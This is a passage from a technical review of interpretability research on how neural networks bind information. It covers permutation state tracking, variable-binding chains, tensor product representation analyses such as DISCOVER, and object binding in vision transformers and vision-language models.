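The order of the permutations matters, but the grouping doesn't. For a sequence of eight, the vector at the last position could develop like this:

- After one round, it represents the combined effect of a₇ and a₈.
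- After two rounds, it represents the effect of a₅ to a₈.
- After three rounds, it represents the effect of all eight.

Each round doubles the length of the stretch that a vector covers, so seven rounds are enough for 100 permutations. Until the last round, the vector represents what a stretch of the sequence would do to any starting order, rather than a state of the objects. This is a third way a model could track objects, besides keeping a record and collecting sentences on demand.

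Li, Guo and Andreas found that the models learned either this associative algorithm or a variant of it. To identify the algorithm, they changed the first permutation in a sequence and then restored the original activations for the beginning of the sequence, at a single layer each time. The length they had to restore to recover the original answer grew exponentially with layer depth. Probes for the current order also succeeded on exponentially longer sequences in deeper layers. Step-by-step updating would have produced linear growth in both tests, which the researchers did not find.

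The variant first determines whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then combines permutations to identify the correct order among those left. In models that use this variant, some early heads attend specifically to permutations made up of an odd number of swaps. The method a model learned depended on its architecture and initial weights, and sometimes only on the order of the training data. Models that learned the plain associative algorithm usually performed better on longer sequences.

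Li, Guo and Andreas point out that their tests give necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm. It's also unclear whether models handle ordinary text this way, because training required the tested models to produce the current state after every change, which ordinary text rarely demands. Tang and colleagues suggest another reason their models didn't combine changes across layers. Their sentences name the objects, so a model can often succeed by finding the right names.

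Permutations also differ from some everyday changes because they can always be undone. Emptying a box, for example, cannot be undone without knowing what was in it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses monoids to cover both reversible and irreversible changes. A monoid is a set of updates with a rule for composing them and one update that changes nothing. As with permutations, composition is associative, so a model could in principle merge "Move the apple to Box B" and "Empty Box B" into one update that leaves the apple in neither box.

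### Chains of assignments

In a program, a variable can take its value from another variable, so finding one value may require following a chain. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on programs with 16 assignments and a final query. In a short example, the assignments are b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the query is for the value of z. The chains had up to four steps, and the programs included chains irrelevant to the query as distractors.

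The model learned in three phases. In the first, it learned only to answer with a digit and was right about 12 per cent of the time. It then learned to give the number on the first or second line, which is often the answer, and its accuracy rose to 56 per cent. In the last phase it learned to follow the chains and reached over 99.9 per cent. It kept the first-line shortcut, though, and when the answer was on the first line, accuracy fell sharply for programs much shorter or longer than those in training. The model could follow chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was further down.

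Wu and colleagues traced the mechanism by changing the number at the start of a chain and patching the resulting vectors into the original run. In programs where the shortcut didn't apply, the number moved along the right-hand sides of the assignments, from "8" to the "b" in q = b, then to the "q" in z = q, and finally to the query. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model reuses the same operation. In four-step chains, patching couldn't trace the number past the second assignment, so the account of longer chains is incomplete.

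The researchers also tested whether the model records the state of the whole program. They trained probes on the vector at the end of each line to decode the values of all 26 possible variables. Probes on the best layer decoded the complete state correctly only 8.9 per cent of the time, and decoded 30.9 per cent of the assigned values correctly. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model tracks only the bindings it needs.

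The probes don't support quite so strong a conclusion. The query comes last, so the vectors on earlier lines can't depend on it. When the number 8 reaches the "q" in z = q, the vector there can't reflect whether the query will be about z or a variable in one of the distractor chains. The model must therefore compute at least some values before the query determines which one is needed. The results would be consistent with a record spread over the program, with each line holding the value of its own variable.

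A better test for such a record would be to decode each variable's value from the vectors at its own line, including lines in distractor chains, and then patch those vectors in programs where the query is about a distractor.

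## Roles and fillers: tensor product analyses

A model that keeps one fact at each token can bind by adding a tag to each vector. This stops working when one vector has to describe a whole sentence. Adding tags for "subject" and "object" to the words in "cats chase dogs" gives cats + subject + dogs + object, which is the same sum as for "dogs chase cats". In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying instead. His scheme divides a structure into roles, which are positions such as the subject of a verb, and fillers, which are the items that occupy them. It multiplies each filler's vector f by its role's vector r and adds up the results:

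T = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

The tensor product f ⊗ r is the matrix that contains the product of each entry of f with each entry of r. T is a tensor product representation.

Both sentences about cats and dogs have the same verb, so we can leave it out at first. We represent cats as (1, 2), dogs as (3, 1), the subject role as (1, 0) and the object role as (1, 1). In the table, a semicolon separates the two rows of each matrix.

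| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's product | cats ⊗ subject = [1 0; 2 0] | dogs ⊗ subject = [3 0; 1 0] |
| Object's product | dogs ⊗ object = [3 3; 1 1] | cats ⊗ object = [1 1; 2 2] |
| **Sum** | [4 3; 3 1] | [4 1; 3 2] |

The left-hand column is (4, 3) in both sums, which is cats plus dogs. The right-hand columns differ, so the two sentences have different representations.

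Recovering a filler from the sum is called unbinding. To find the subject, we multiply the matrix by a vector whose dot product with the subject role is 1 and with the object role is 0, which here is (1, −1). For "cats chase dogs" this gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is cats, and for "dogs chase cats" it gives (4 − 1, 3 − 2) = (3, 1), which is dogs. The unbinding vector depends only on the roles, so it works for any pair of animals.

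Unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A two-dimensional space can contain at most two such vectors, so adding a role for the verb would require a third dimension.

### Fixed roles turn products into directions

The multiplication seems to conflict with the linear representation hypothesis, but it doesn't if the set of roles is fixed. For a fixed role, f ⊗ r is a linear function of f. If a matrix W then converts the tensor product into a vector of the network's size, the sentence becomes

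h = A_subject f_cats + A_verb f_chase + A_object f_dogs + b

where each A is a fixed matrix and b is a constant vector. This is additive matrix binding with one matrix per role. If the fillers are fixed too, h is a sum of ordinary directions, such as one for "cats as subject".

Unlike a dictionary of separate directions, the tensor product constrains how these directions are related. Every role matrix is a weighted sum of the same few matrices, with the entries of the role vector as the weights. In the example, A_subject would be W₁ and A_object would be W₁ + W₂.

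Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for this kind of relation in the small GPT trained on Othello moves. Ordinary probes use 192 directions, one for each combination of the board's 64 squares and three states (mine, yours or empty). The new probe treated squares as roles and states as fillers. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, it reached 99 per cent accuracy using 57.5 per cent as many parameters as the ordinary probes. A standard low-rank compression of the 192 directions to about the same size reached only 85 per cent. Multiplying a square's vector by a state's vector and mapping the product back into the network's space nearly reproduced the direction an ordinary probe had learned for that combination.

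The accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same kind of probe also reached 99 per cent on a control, in which the researchers made artificial activations with an unrelated random vector for each combination of square and state. The geometry of the fitted squares is more informative. For the real network, about 60 per cent of a square's nearest neighbours in the fitted space were also its neighbours on the board. Distances in rows and columns explained 54 per cent of the variance in similarity between squares, compared with 24 per cent in the control. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself represents the board with tensor products.

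### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

A probe reads selected information out of a vector. DISCOVER, a method for testing Smolensky's proposal, tries to reconstruct the whole vector:

1. The researchers decide which fillers and roles each input contains.
2. They fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b comes as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
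3. They put the formula's vectors in place of the network's on new inputs and check whether the rest of the network still produces the right answer.

The fitting uses only the network's vectors, so it can't adjust the formula to get particular answers out of the network.

McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky introduced the method in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), which studied recurrent networks. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and update a single vector. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues including Smolensky, extended the method to other architectures and to large language models.

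The researchers trained small networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of one to six letters, with ten networks for each combination of the three tasks and four architectures. The roles that worked best gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, such as "second from the left and third from the right". With these roles, the networks produced the entire correct output from the formula's vectors more than 99 per cent of the time on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and 97.3 per cent in the other.

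Giving every letter the same role, which reduces the formula to a list of the letters present, worked badly on all three tasks. It worked much better for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. This suggests that the method doesn't find the original order in networks whose task doesn't depend on it.

One of the four architectures was a standard transformer, which can keep each letter at its own token, so its results are weak evidence of how a single vector combines several items. McCoy and colleagues therefore included a modified transformer whose output stage could read only the vector at the first position, so that this vector had to contain the whole list.

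### Full stops in seven language models

In language models, the researchers first studied the vector at the full stop after a list or sentence. They used seven models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from that vector. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder always reconstructed the words correctly, both from the models' vectors and from vectors produced by a formula with roles for subject, verb and object.

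On more varied sentences, the decoder did better with the formula's vectors than with the model's own, even though it had trained only on the model's. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it reconstructed 96 per cent of sentences from the formula's vectors and 71 per cent from the model's. McCoy and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model has a noisy version of the formula's structure, and that the formula removes the noise.

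The researchers also give the formula the exact words and their positions, an advantage the model doesn't have. Even if the full stop usually contains only a faint trace of the seventh word, fitting the formula to thousands of sentences can still find the direction for that word in that position, and the formula then adds it at full strength every time. The decoder's success therefore shows that the formula uses the right directions, but not that the model had stored every word of a given sentence.

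Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, measured how much of the vector such a formula captures. For simple sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", it explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in the vector at the full stop in three language models, compared with over 90 per cent in models designed to produce sentence vectors. Much of what the language models store there may be unrelated to who did what.

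### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

The decoder's answers don't show whether a language model uses the structure, so McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20b using its own answers on six tasks: short calculations, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code, and three kinds of grammatical rewriting, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. The code task requires binding because each prompt defines two functions and two lists, in varying order, and then applies one of the functions to one of the lists.

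The researchers kept the vectors for the instructions and worked examples and replaced those for the rest of the prompt with vectors from the formula, at every token and in all 25 layers. In the formula, each token's vector represented that token and all the varying tokens before it. Each role named the positions of both the earlier and the current word, as in "subject noun, as represented at the verb". With these roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task. Formulas that represented only one word at each token did worse, which suggests that the model's vectors combine information about several words.

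Replacing everything at once has the drawback already seen at the full stop, since the researchers' analysis of the prompt supplies the structure. Editing one role in the model's own vectors is a stricter test. To change "The clever doctor helped the lawyer" into "The doctor helped the clever lawyer", for example, the edit is

h′ = h − W(f_clever ⊗ r_subject adjective) + W(f_clever ⊗ r_object adjective)

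The rest of the vector stays as the model computed it. A successful edit makes the model answer as if it had read the second sentence. Because later tokens also carry information about "clever", the researchers make a corresponding edit at each affected token and layer. They ran 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the intended answer 90.3 per cent of the time on average. These are the results for edits that changed an item's role:

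| Edit | Intended answer |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

Editing only the moved word's own token worked much less well than the full edit. When the researchers instead replaced one word with another, editing that word's token alone worked nearly as well as the full edit. GPT-OSS-20b thus seems to store a word's identity mostly at its own token but spread information about its role over later tokens.

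To test whether the edits merely changed word order, the researchers compared pairs of edits. Both edits in a pair move an adjective between the same two positions in the sentence, such as from fifth to eighth, but between different grammatical roles. If only word order mattered, each edit should also work on the sentences designed for the other edit. The edits worked 94 to 100 per cent of the time on their own sentences. When they were swapped, 12 of the 16 success rates were 7 per cent or lower, but the remaining four, all involving relative clauses, ranged from 38 to 61 per cent. The edits therefore depend on grammatical role, but for relative clauses they are not fully separate from word order.

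### Pairs withheld from the fit

None of these results shows that the network builds "cats as subject" from a vector for cats and a vector for subjects. The network could instead have a conjunctive feature for every filler-role pair, and the formula might fit just as well.

The formula for the simple sentences was large enough to hold such a table. It used 100 numbers for each filler and 100 for each role, but the sentences contained only 96 different words and three roles. W could therefore assign an arbitrary vector to each of the 176 possible pairs. The good fit still supports the substantial claim that a sentence's representation is approximately a sum of one vector per pair, because the formula has to approximate 102,400 possible sentences by adding three of those vectors and a constant. It doesn't support the further claim that each pair's vector is made of separate filler and role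 parts.

To separate the two, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs from the fitting. They might fit the formula to lists where the letter C appears in any position but the third, then use it to predict the network's vector for a list with C in third place. If the network stores every pair as a unit, the other pairs contain no information about the missing one. The best available method is then to identify the leftover letters and assign them to the empty positions at random. For a list with n withheld pairs, this succeeds with probability 1/n!, or one time in six for three pairs.

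The researchers also checked this reasoning on two artificial encoders, one that used tensor products and one that assigned each pair an unrelated random vector. DISCOVER approximated both well on familiar pairs, but on unfamiliar pairs it approximated only the tensor product encoder well.

The trained networks mostly behaved like the tensor product encoder. The formula did clearly better than the random-placement baseline for all but one combination of small architecture and task. It also did clearly better for the full-stop vectors in the middle layers of all seven language models, but in some models' first layer it did no better than the baseline.

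These results depended on a penalty for using more dimensions than the formula needs. For the full-stop vectors, accuracy with five unfamiliar pairs was zero without the penalty and 86 to 90 per cent with it. Without the penalty, a formula with enough dimensions to store each pair separately may do so, even if the network's vectors follow a simpler rule. The table shows the penalty's effect in GPT-OSS-20b with two unfamiliar pairs, where the baseline is 50 per cent. These scores are for the withheld pairs that the researchers used to set the penalty's strength, so they may be slightly too high.

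| Task | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Syllogisms | 79% | 94% |
| Code | 93% | 100% |
| Three grammar tasks | 100% | 100% |

For every task except arithmetic, these results are good evidence against a separate, unrelated feature for each pair. In arithmetic, the model may store each number and its place as a unit.

The researchers withheld pairs only from the formula, and the networks had trained without that restriction, so the result doesn't show that the networks themselves can handle new pairs. Other experiments have found that networks often fail on familiar words in unfamiliar positions. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may give related pairs related vectors without giving the network a way to construct vectors for pairs that weren't in its training data.

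### Who chooses the roles

The researchers choose the roles in this version of DISCOVER, and their choice affects the results. For recurrent networks that reverse a list, positions counted from the left worked poorly, even though they describe the list accurately, while positions counted from the right worked nearly as well as positions from both ends. Using more roles doesn't guarantee better results. Identifying each letter by its two neighbours requires 729 roles, but for copying, reversing and interleaving, this scheme always did worse than the 21 roles based on position from both ends.

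In GPT-OSS-20b, the comparison is harder to interpret because the best scheme also had the most roles in five of the six tasks. A scheme can also succeed while including information that the network doesn't record. If a network records only positions from the left, a formula whose roles include positions from both ends can still fit it perfectly by using only the left position in each role. So a successful scheme contains enough information to describe the network's vectors, but may not be the scheme the network uses.

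In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019), Soulos and colleagues developed a version of the method that learns the roles itself. They used it on recurrent networks and also introduced the technique of editing one role-filler pair at a time. McCoy and colleagues returned to hand-chosen roles to study how networks represent structure without also having to discover which structure to look for. That restricts their analysis to tasks whose structure is already clear, and ordinary text rarely comes with a description of its structure.

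### What a flexible mapping can prove

If the mapping between a theory and a network is flexible enough, almost any theory will fit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for interchange interventions, which swap parts of a network's activations, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If a researcher may first transform the activations with any reversible function, however complicated, then any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, such as that no layer loses information about the input.

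In their experiments on a task where a language model has to choose between two names, non-linear mappings matched an algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, a complex mapping fitted almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only once training had finished.

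DISCOVER's mapping, W, is linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, and the experiments with linear mappings are somewhat reassuring. But Sutter and colleagues' linear mappings could only rotate or reflect the activations, whereas W can also stretch some directions and discard others. In GPT-OSS-20b, W turned 5,000 products into 2,880 activations.

More of the flexibility comes from the roles. The researchers write the program that assigns them, and it can be as non-linear as they like. At the extreme, it could treat each complete sentence as one filler in a single role. The formula would then be a lookup table that fits any network on the sentences in the table and predicts nothing about others. Testing on new sentences rules this out, and the withheld pairs rule out a table of unrelated pairs for most tasks. But in the arithmetic task, a number's role includes the operators before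 it, so the program has already done part of the analysis that the network would need to do. Fitting the same roles to a language model with random weights would be a helpful control.

A linear formula may also be too restrictive for some networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that learned clearly non-linear representations for repeating sequences, but reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly. Non-linear representations don't always conflict with tensor products. If two role vectors point in the same direction but have different lengths, a pair might become 0.7a + 0.3b, which is still a tensor product representation even though no linear unbinding can separate the two items. Zhang and McCoy found small recurrent networks in which linear probes failed to recover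 some positions fully, although the networks still gave almost perfect answers when vectors computed from a tensor product formula replaced their own.

### Attention as a form of unbinding

McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks calculate tensor products. They compare their work to describing the structure of a feather without explaining how it grows. Their formula also covers vector symbolic architectures, a family of schemes that combine a role and a filler into a vector of the same length as each, so that complex structures don't need ever larger vectors. One such scheme multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The result is the diagonal of the matrix f ⊗ r, and W can pick out that diagonal. DISCOVER would therefore fit a network that used this scheme, but wouldn't reveal that the network used it.

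Dhayalkar (2025), in *Attention as Binding*, argues that attention itself works approximately like a vector symbolic architecture. Keys serve as roles, values as fillers and the query as the cue for unbinding. The algebra supports the comparison. If a head stored its keys and values in one matrix, Σⱼ vⱼ ⊗ kⱼ, multiplying that matrix by a query q would give

Σⱼ (kⱼ · q) vⱼ

Real attention also adds up the values weighted by the scores kⱼ · q, but it first passes the scores through a softmax. When Bob's binding ID in the query matches the ID in the key at "London", the ID acts as the role and the city as the filler.

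Dhayalkar presents this as a conceptual synthesis and says the analogy works best when different keys are nearly perpendicular and each query attends to only a few positions. It works less well for heads that do several jobs at once or spread their attention widely.

The analogy explains how a model can retrieve a bound item when each pair has its own token, while DISCOVER describes vectors that already combine several items. Attention could also produce those combined vectors. For example, one head at the full stop might always attend to the subject and another to the object. Each head multiplies what it copies by its own fixed matrix, so the two heads would add A_subject f_cats and A_object f_dogs to the full stop's vector. DISCOVER's formula would fit the result exactly, even though the network never multiplied a filler vector by a role vector.

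## Binding in image models and vision-language models

A language model receives the word "square" as a single token, which gives it an obvious place to store the square's colour. A vision transformer instead cuts an image into a grid of small patches and gives each patch a vector, and one object can cover hundreds of patches. The model has to group the patches that belong to each object before it can represent that the square is red and the circle is blue.

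Grouping patches into objects is harder when an image contains two identical squares, because their patches look the same. Language models can use the order in which entities are mentioned to tell them apart. Images have no such order, but every patch has a location, which can serve the same purpose.

### Binding errors in earlier models

Much of the early work studied CLIP, which has one network that turns an image into a single vector and another that does the same for a caption. Training brings the vectors of matching images and captions close together. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) asked whether CLIP can distinguish a cube behind a sphere from a sphere behind a cube. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) summarises this line of work as showing that CLIP reliably recognises single concepts such as "red" and "square",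 but struggles to tell which of them go together when a scene contains several objects.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina et al., 2025) found that CLIP ignores which attribute belongs to which object when it matches images with captions. Probes trained only on image vectors, or only on caption vectors, can still recover this pairing, so CLIP's image and text encoders seem to represent it in ways that don't match.

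Uselis and colleagues estimated a vector for each object by averaging CLIP's vectors for the scenes that contain it. The sum of two object vectors accounted for 75 to 84 per cent of the variance in CLIP's vectors for images of two objects. When they subtracted one object's vector from a scene's vector and added another's, probes identified the new contents with 94 to 99 per cent accuracy.

If a scene's vector is the sum of its objects' vectors, it preserves which colour goes with which shape only if each object's vector is more than its colour plus its shape. CLIP's object vectors are close to such sums, so the pairing must depend on the part that the sum leaves out. Uselis and colleagues found that the rule for building objects from concepts differs between combinations and that a simple network couldn't learn it. CLIP therefore seems to memorise objects as something like conjunctive features,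 and its image and text networks probably memorise them differently. But small transformers that the team trained from scratch on enough combinations learned to multiply colour and shape features, and could match images with descriptions of objects they had never seen.

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, found binding errors in vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. They adapted a search task that Treisman and Gelade had given to people. When the target was a green circle among red circles, the models always detected it, even among 50 distractors. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, their accuracy was about 90 per cent with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew.

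Crowding alone doesn't explain these errors. The models counted objects more accurately when each had its own colour and shape than when all of them looked alike. They made more mistakes describing scenes that contained sets like a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which can lead a model to report a yellow X. The error rates are two years old and are weak evidence about current models, but they prompted much of the later work on mechanisms.

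### Deciding whether two patches share an object

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested models with no built-in mechanism for separating objects. They trained probes to use the vectors of two image patches to decide whether the patches are on the same object.

The simplest probe gives each patch a score and adds the scores, w·x + w·y + b. Suppose patches on a dog score 1 and patches on a cat score 3. Two dog patches then total 2, two cat patches total 6, and one of each totals 4. Because the mixed pair is always in between, no threshold can separate it from both matching pairs. Multiplication solves the problem. If the network marks the dog with +1 and the cat with −1, the product is 1 for every matching pair and −1 for every mixed one. Li and colleagues' quadratic probe extends this to many objects:

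score = xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b

The matrices W₁ and W₂ project each patch onto a few directions, and the dot product measures how well the projections match. An attention head compares queries with keys in the same way, so Li and colleagues expected the information to have this form.

A probe that reads one patch at a time has a different problem, because "same object" is a relation between patches. The researcher has to number the objects and train the probe to predict each patch's number. But a network might give a dog in one photograph the same mark as a bus in another, much as language models reuse binding IDs across texts, so the mark would have no fixed label for the probe to learn. A test on pairs of patches only needs the marks to match within one image. Li and colleagues found that assigning each patch to an object and then comparing the assignments worked less well than comparing the vectors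 directly. They attribute this to the information lost when a probe reduces a vector to a category.

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always predicts "different" is right 72.6 per cent of the time. The quadratic probe reached 90.2 per cent on DINOv2-Large, which is trained without labels to produce consistent representations of different views of an image. It reached 84.2 per cent on a model trained to classify images and 82.9 per cent on CLIP, but only 76.3 per cent on MAE, which is trained to fill in hidden patches. The signal therefore depends on the training objective and isn't guaranteed by the architecture alone.

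To see whether DINOv2 relies on this signal, Li and colleagues took the part of each patch's vector that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of the image. A standard score for separating individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent. Replacing each patch's signal with the average for its object raised the score to 37.0 per cent. Shuffling could also lower the score for reasons unrelated to binding, and Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance.

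The signal also varies with distance, which the 90 per cent figure doesn't show. Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can do well by joining neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how often a probe joins two patches of the same object as the distance between them changes. In photographs from the COCO dataset, the probability was 0.69 for the closest pairs and 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. In another dataset, the curves were nearly the same for small and large objects, so distance matters more than size.

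Singal's probes were also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. The gap was only about 5 or 6 points when patches were simply compared by the similarity of their vectors. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that in an image of several red cars, the middle layers of DINOv2 distinguished the cars, while later layers increasingly grouped them together as cars.

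### Telling two zebras apart

A stricter test removes distance and category as clues. *Objects as Addresses* (Sabri et al., 2026) compared pairs of patches on the same animal, person or thing with pairs on two individuals of the same category. Every pair on one individual was matched with a pair across two individuals that had the same separation. If two patches on one zebra were three rows and one column apart, for example, the test included a pair with that separation across two zebras. Without this matching, distance alone gave a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

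The study compared the queries, keys, values and attention weights that eight vision transformers already compute, without training a probe. It used one set of images to choose the best layer and head and another to test them. In DINOv2, attention weights scored 0.795, values 0.636 and the residual stream 0.563. Queries, keys or attention weights did best in all eight models. In the heads that separated individuals best, the values were better at distinguishing categories. The heads therefore distinguish two zebras mainly through which patches each patch attends to, while the information they copy is more about the zebra category.

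Patches on one individual tend to look at the same region of the image. Sabri and colleagues call the average location that a patch attends to its attention address:

μᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention from patch i to patch j, and pⱼ is the row and column of patch j. In photographs of several people, using these two numbers to judge whether two different body parts belonged to the same person gave a score of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for the full residual vector of 768 numbers. When the researchers pasted identical copies of a zebra into a scene, each copy had its own address. Moving one copy moved its address and left the other's almost unchanged.

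The address works as a tag because it is shared by everything on one object and differs between objects. Unlike a binding ID, it has a clear meaning, since it is a place in the image. The head gets this place partly from a spatial pattern in the keys. Averaged over many images, the key at row r and column c is approximately a quadratic function of r and c. A query can therefore favour any region of the image through five numbers:

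F(r, c) = αr + βc + γr² + δc² + εrc

With suitable values, F has a single peak, so the head reads whatever is near that point. To test this, the researchers replaced the five numbers in a query from a patch on one person with those from a patch on another person. The head's attention moved to the other person. Across 215 scenes, the predicted movement explained 82 per cent of the variation in the actual movement. An equally large change to other parts of the query had little effect.

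The edit controls what this one head reads, but not which person the network as a whole assigns the patch to. Later heads that distinguish individuals still favoured the original person. The experiment also doesn't show whether any task depends on the head.

The MAE results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. MAE had one of the weakest signals in Li and colleagues' tests and was near chance in Singal's, but its attention scored 0.812 here, the highest of the eight models. Sabri and colleagues used smaller versions of the models and chose the best head, while Singal checked only one layer of MAE. Applying both tests to the same MAE model, layer by layer, would show whether its binding information is missing from the residual stream or only hard for a trained probe to find.

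### Measuring binding in bits

Grouping patches doesn't guarantee that a model gets the attributes right. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define a quantity that measures whether it does. Let F list which features are present in a scene, such as red or square, and let O list which objects are present, such as a red square. If Z is the model's representation of the scene, its binding information is

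B(Z) = I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing Z, in bits, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Some of this information may come just from knowing the features, because a scene with nothing red can't contain a red square. A second measure subtracts that part:

B*(Z) = I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

Suppose every scene contains either a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle, with equal probability. All four features are always present, so F provides no information and H(O) is 1 bit. A vector that only lists the features has 0 bits of binding information, while one that specifies which color goes with which shape has 1 bit.

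Nobody can calculate H(O | Z) directly for a real network, so Huang and colleagues train probes to predict O from Z. A probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than H(O | Z), so subtracting this error from H(O) gives a lower bound on B. The estimate of B* is less reliable because it also adds the error of a probe for the features, and may be too high if that probe is poor.

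Researchers tested DINOv2-Large on images of 18 objects, drawn from 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. The model produces a vector for each image patch and a summary vector for the whole image. The table shows how much binding information each probe recovered beyond the features.

| Vectors | Probe | Binding information beyond the features |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Linear | 0.3 bits (0.8%) |
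| Summary | Quadratic | 12.5 bits (37.9%) |
| Summary | Deep network | 13.9 bits (42.4%) |
| All patches | Attention, then quadratic | 31.0 bits (94.1%) |

The linear probe recovers almost no information from the summary vector about which colour goes with which shape. The quadratic probe, which multiplies coordinates of the vector together, recovers far more. A much larger deep network recovers only a little more than the quadratic probe, so most of the recoverable information seems to be in products of two coordinates. If the model had a clear, separate direction for each coloured shape, the linear probe should have found it, so its poor performance is also evidence against conjunctive features in this vector.

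Huang and colleagues then made the quadratic probes share weights. The probe for "red square" used the same weights for "red" as the probe for "red circle", and multiplied a colour reading by a shape reading. Sharing weights lost only 2.4 bits, so one general rule for combining colours and shapes recovers most of the information that the separate probes did.

Linear probes can recover objects from CLIP's vectors for two-object scenes, and Uselis and colleagues explain why. A vector that summarizes 18 objects has much more interference, so the case against linear probes is strongest for crowded scenes that a model has compressed into one vector.

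The attention probe succeeds in a simpler way, by selecting the patches on the object in question and reading the colour and shape there. The patches of different objects are already separate, so the probe doesn't need a tag to connect a colour to a distant shape. Its success shows that an object's own patches contain both its colour and its shape, but not that the model itself looks them up this way. Huang and colleagues note that their measure covers only what a probe can decode.

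Their comparison of models also suggests that grouping patches and binding attributes are different abilities. DINOv2-Large was better than CLIP at detecting whether two patches belonged to the same object, but on artificial images of coloured shapes, CLIP's summary vectors contained 47.7 per cent of the possible binding information and DINOv2's contained 41.8 per cent. Similarly, Singal found that occlusion had no effect on grouping patches once object size was taken into account, while Huang and colleagues found less binding information in scenes with more occlusion.

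### Positions as binding IDs

A vision-language model connects a vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, to a language model. The language model receives the encoder's vectors as tokens, along with the words of the prompt. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how one such model, Qwen2-VL-7B, completes a caption that describes all but one of the objects in an image. They found three steps:

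1. At the words that describe an object, the model finds that object in the image and retrieves its position.
2. At the last token, a group of attention heads uses these positions to work out where the missing object is.
3. Further heads use that position to attend to the object's patches and copy its colour and shape.

This is a lookback in which the mark is a location, which Assouel and colleagues call a position ID. To separate the last two steps, they patched the outputs of individual heads at the last token, using outputs from an image in which two objects had swapped places. Patching heads in layers 18 to 21 moved the answer towards the object that the caption had already described, because the position they supplied now pointed to it. When the patches came from an image with a new object in the same place, patching heads in layers 21 to 27 carried over the new object's colour.

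They also swapped two objects' position IDs directly, applying Feng and Steinhardt's binding-ID swap to the keys of the image patches. When they did this in layers 21 to 28 and asked for a shape's colour, the swap worked in 93 to 99 per cent of cases.

Position IDs were weaker in images where objects shared features. These images contained nine objects, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes, while the comparison images contained nine objects that each had their own colour and shape. Assouel and colleagues tried to repair the weak IDs by replacing the last token's vector at layer 18 with an average from images with distinct objects where the missing object was in the same place.

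| Grid | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The patch closed about half of the gap, so some of the errors must arise before the model looks up the object's features. Errors that remain after patching could come from the lookup itself. But the researchers have to know where the missing object is to choose the right patch, so the patch would work whether the model had picked the wrong place or represented the right one only faintly. Assouel and colleagues don't know why shared features weaken the position IDs.

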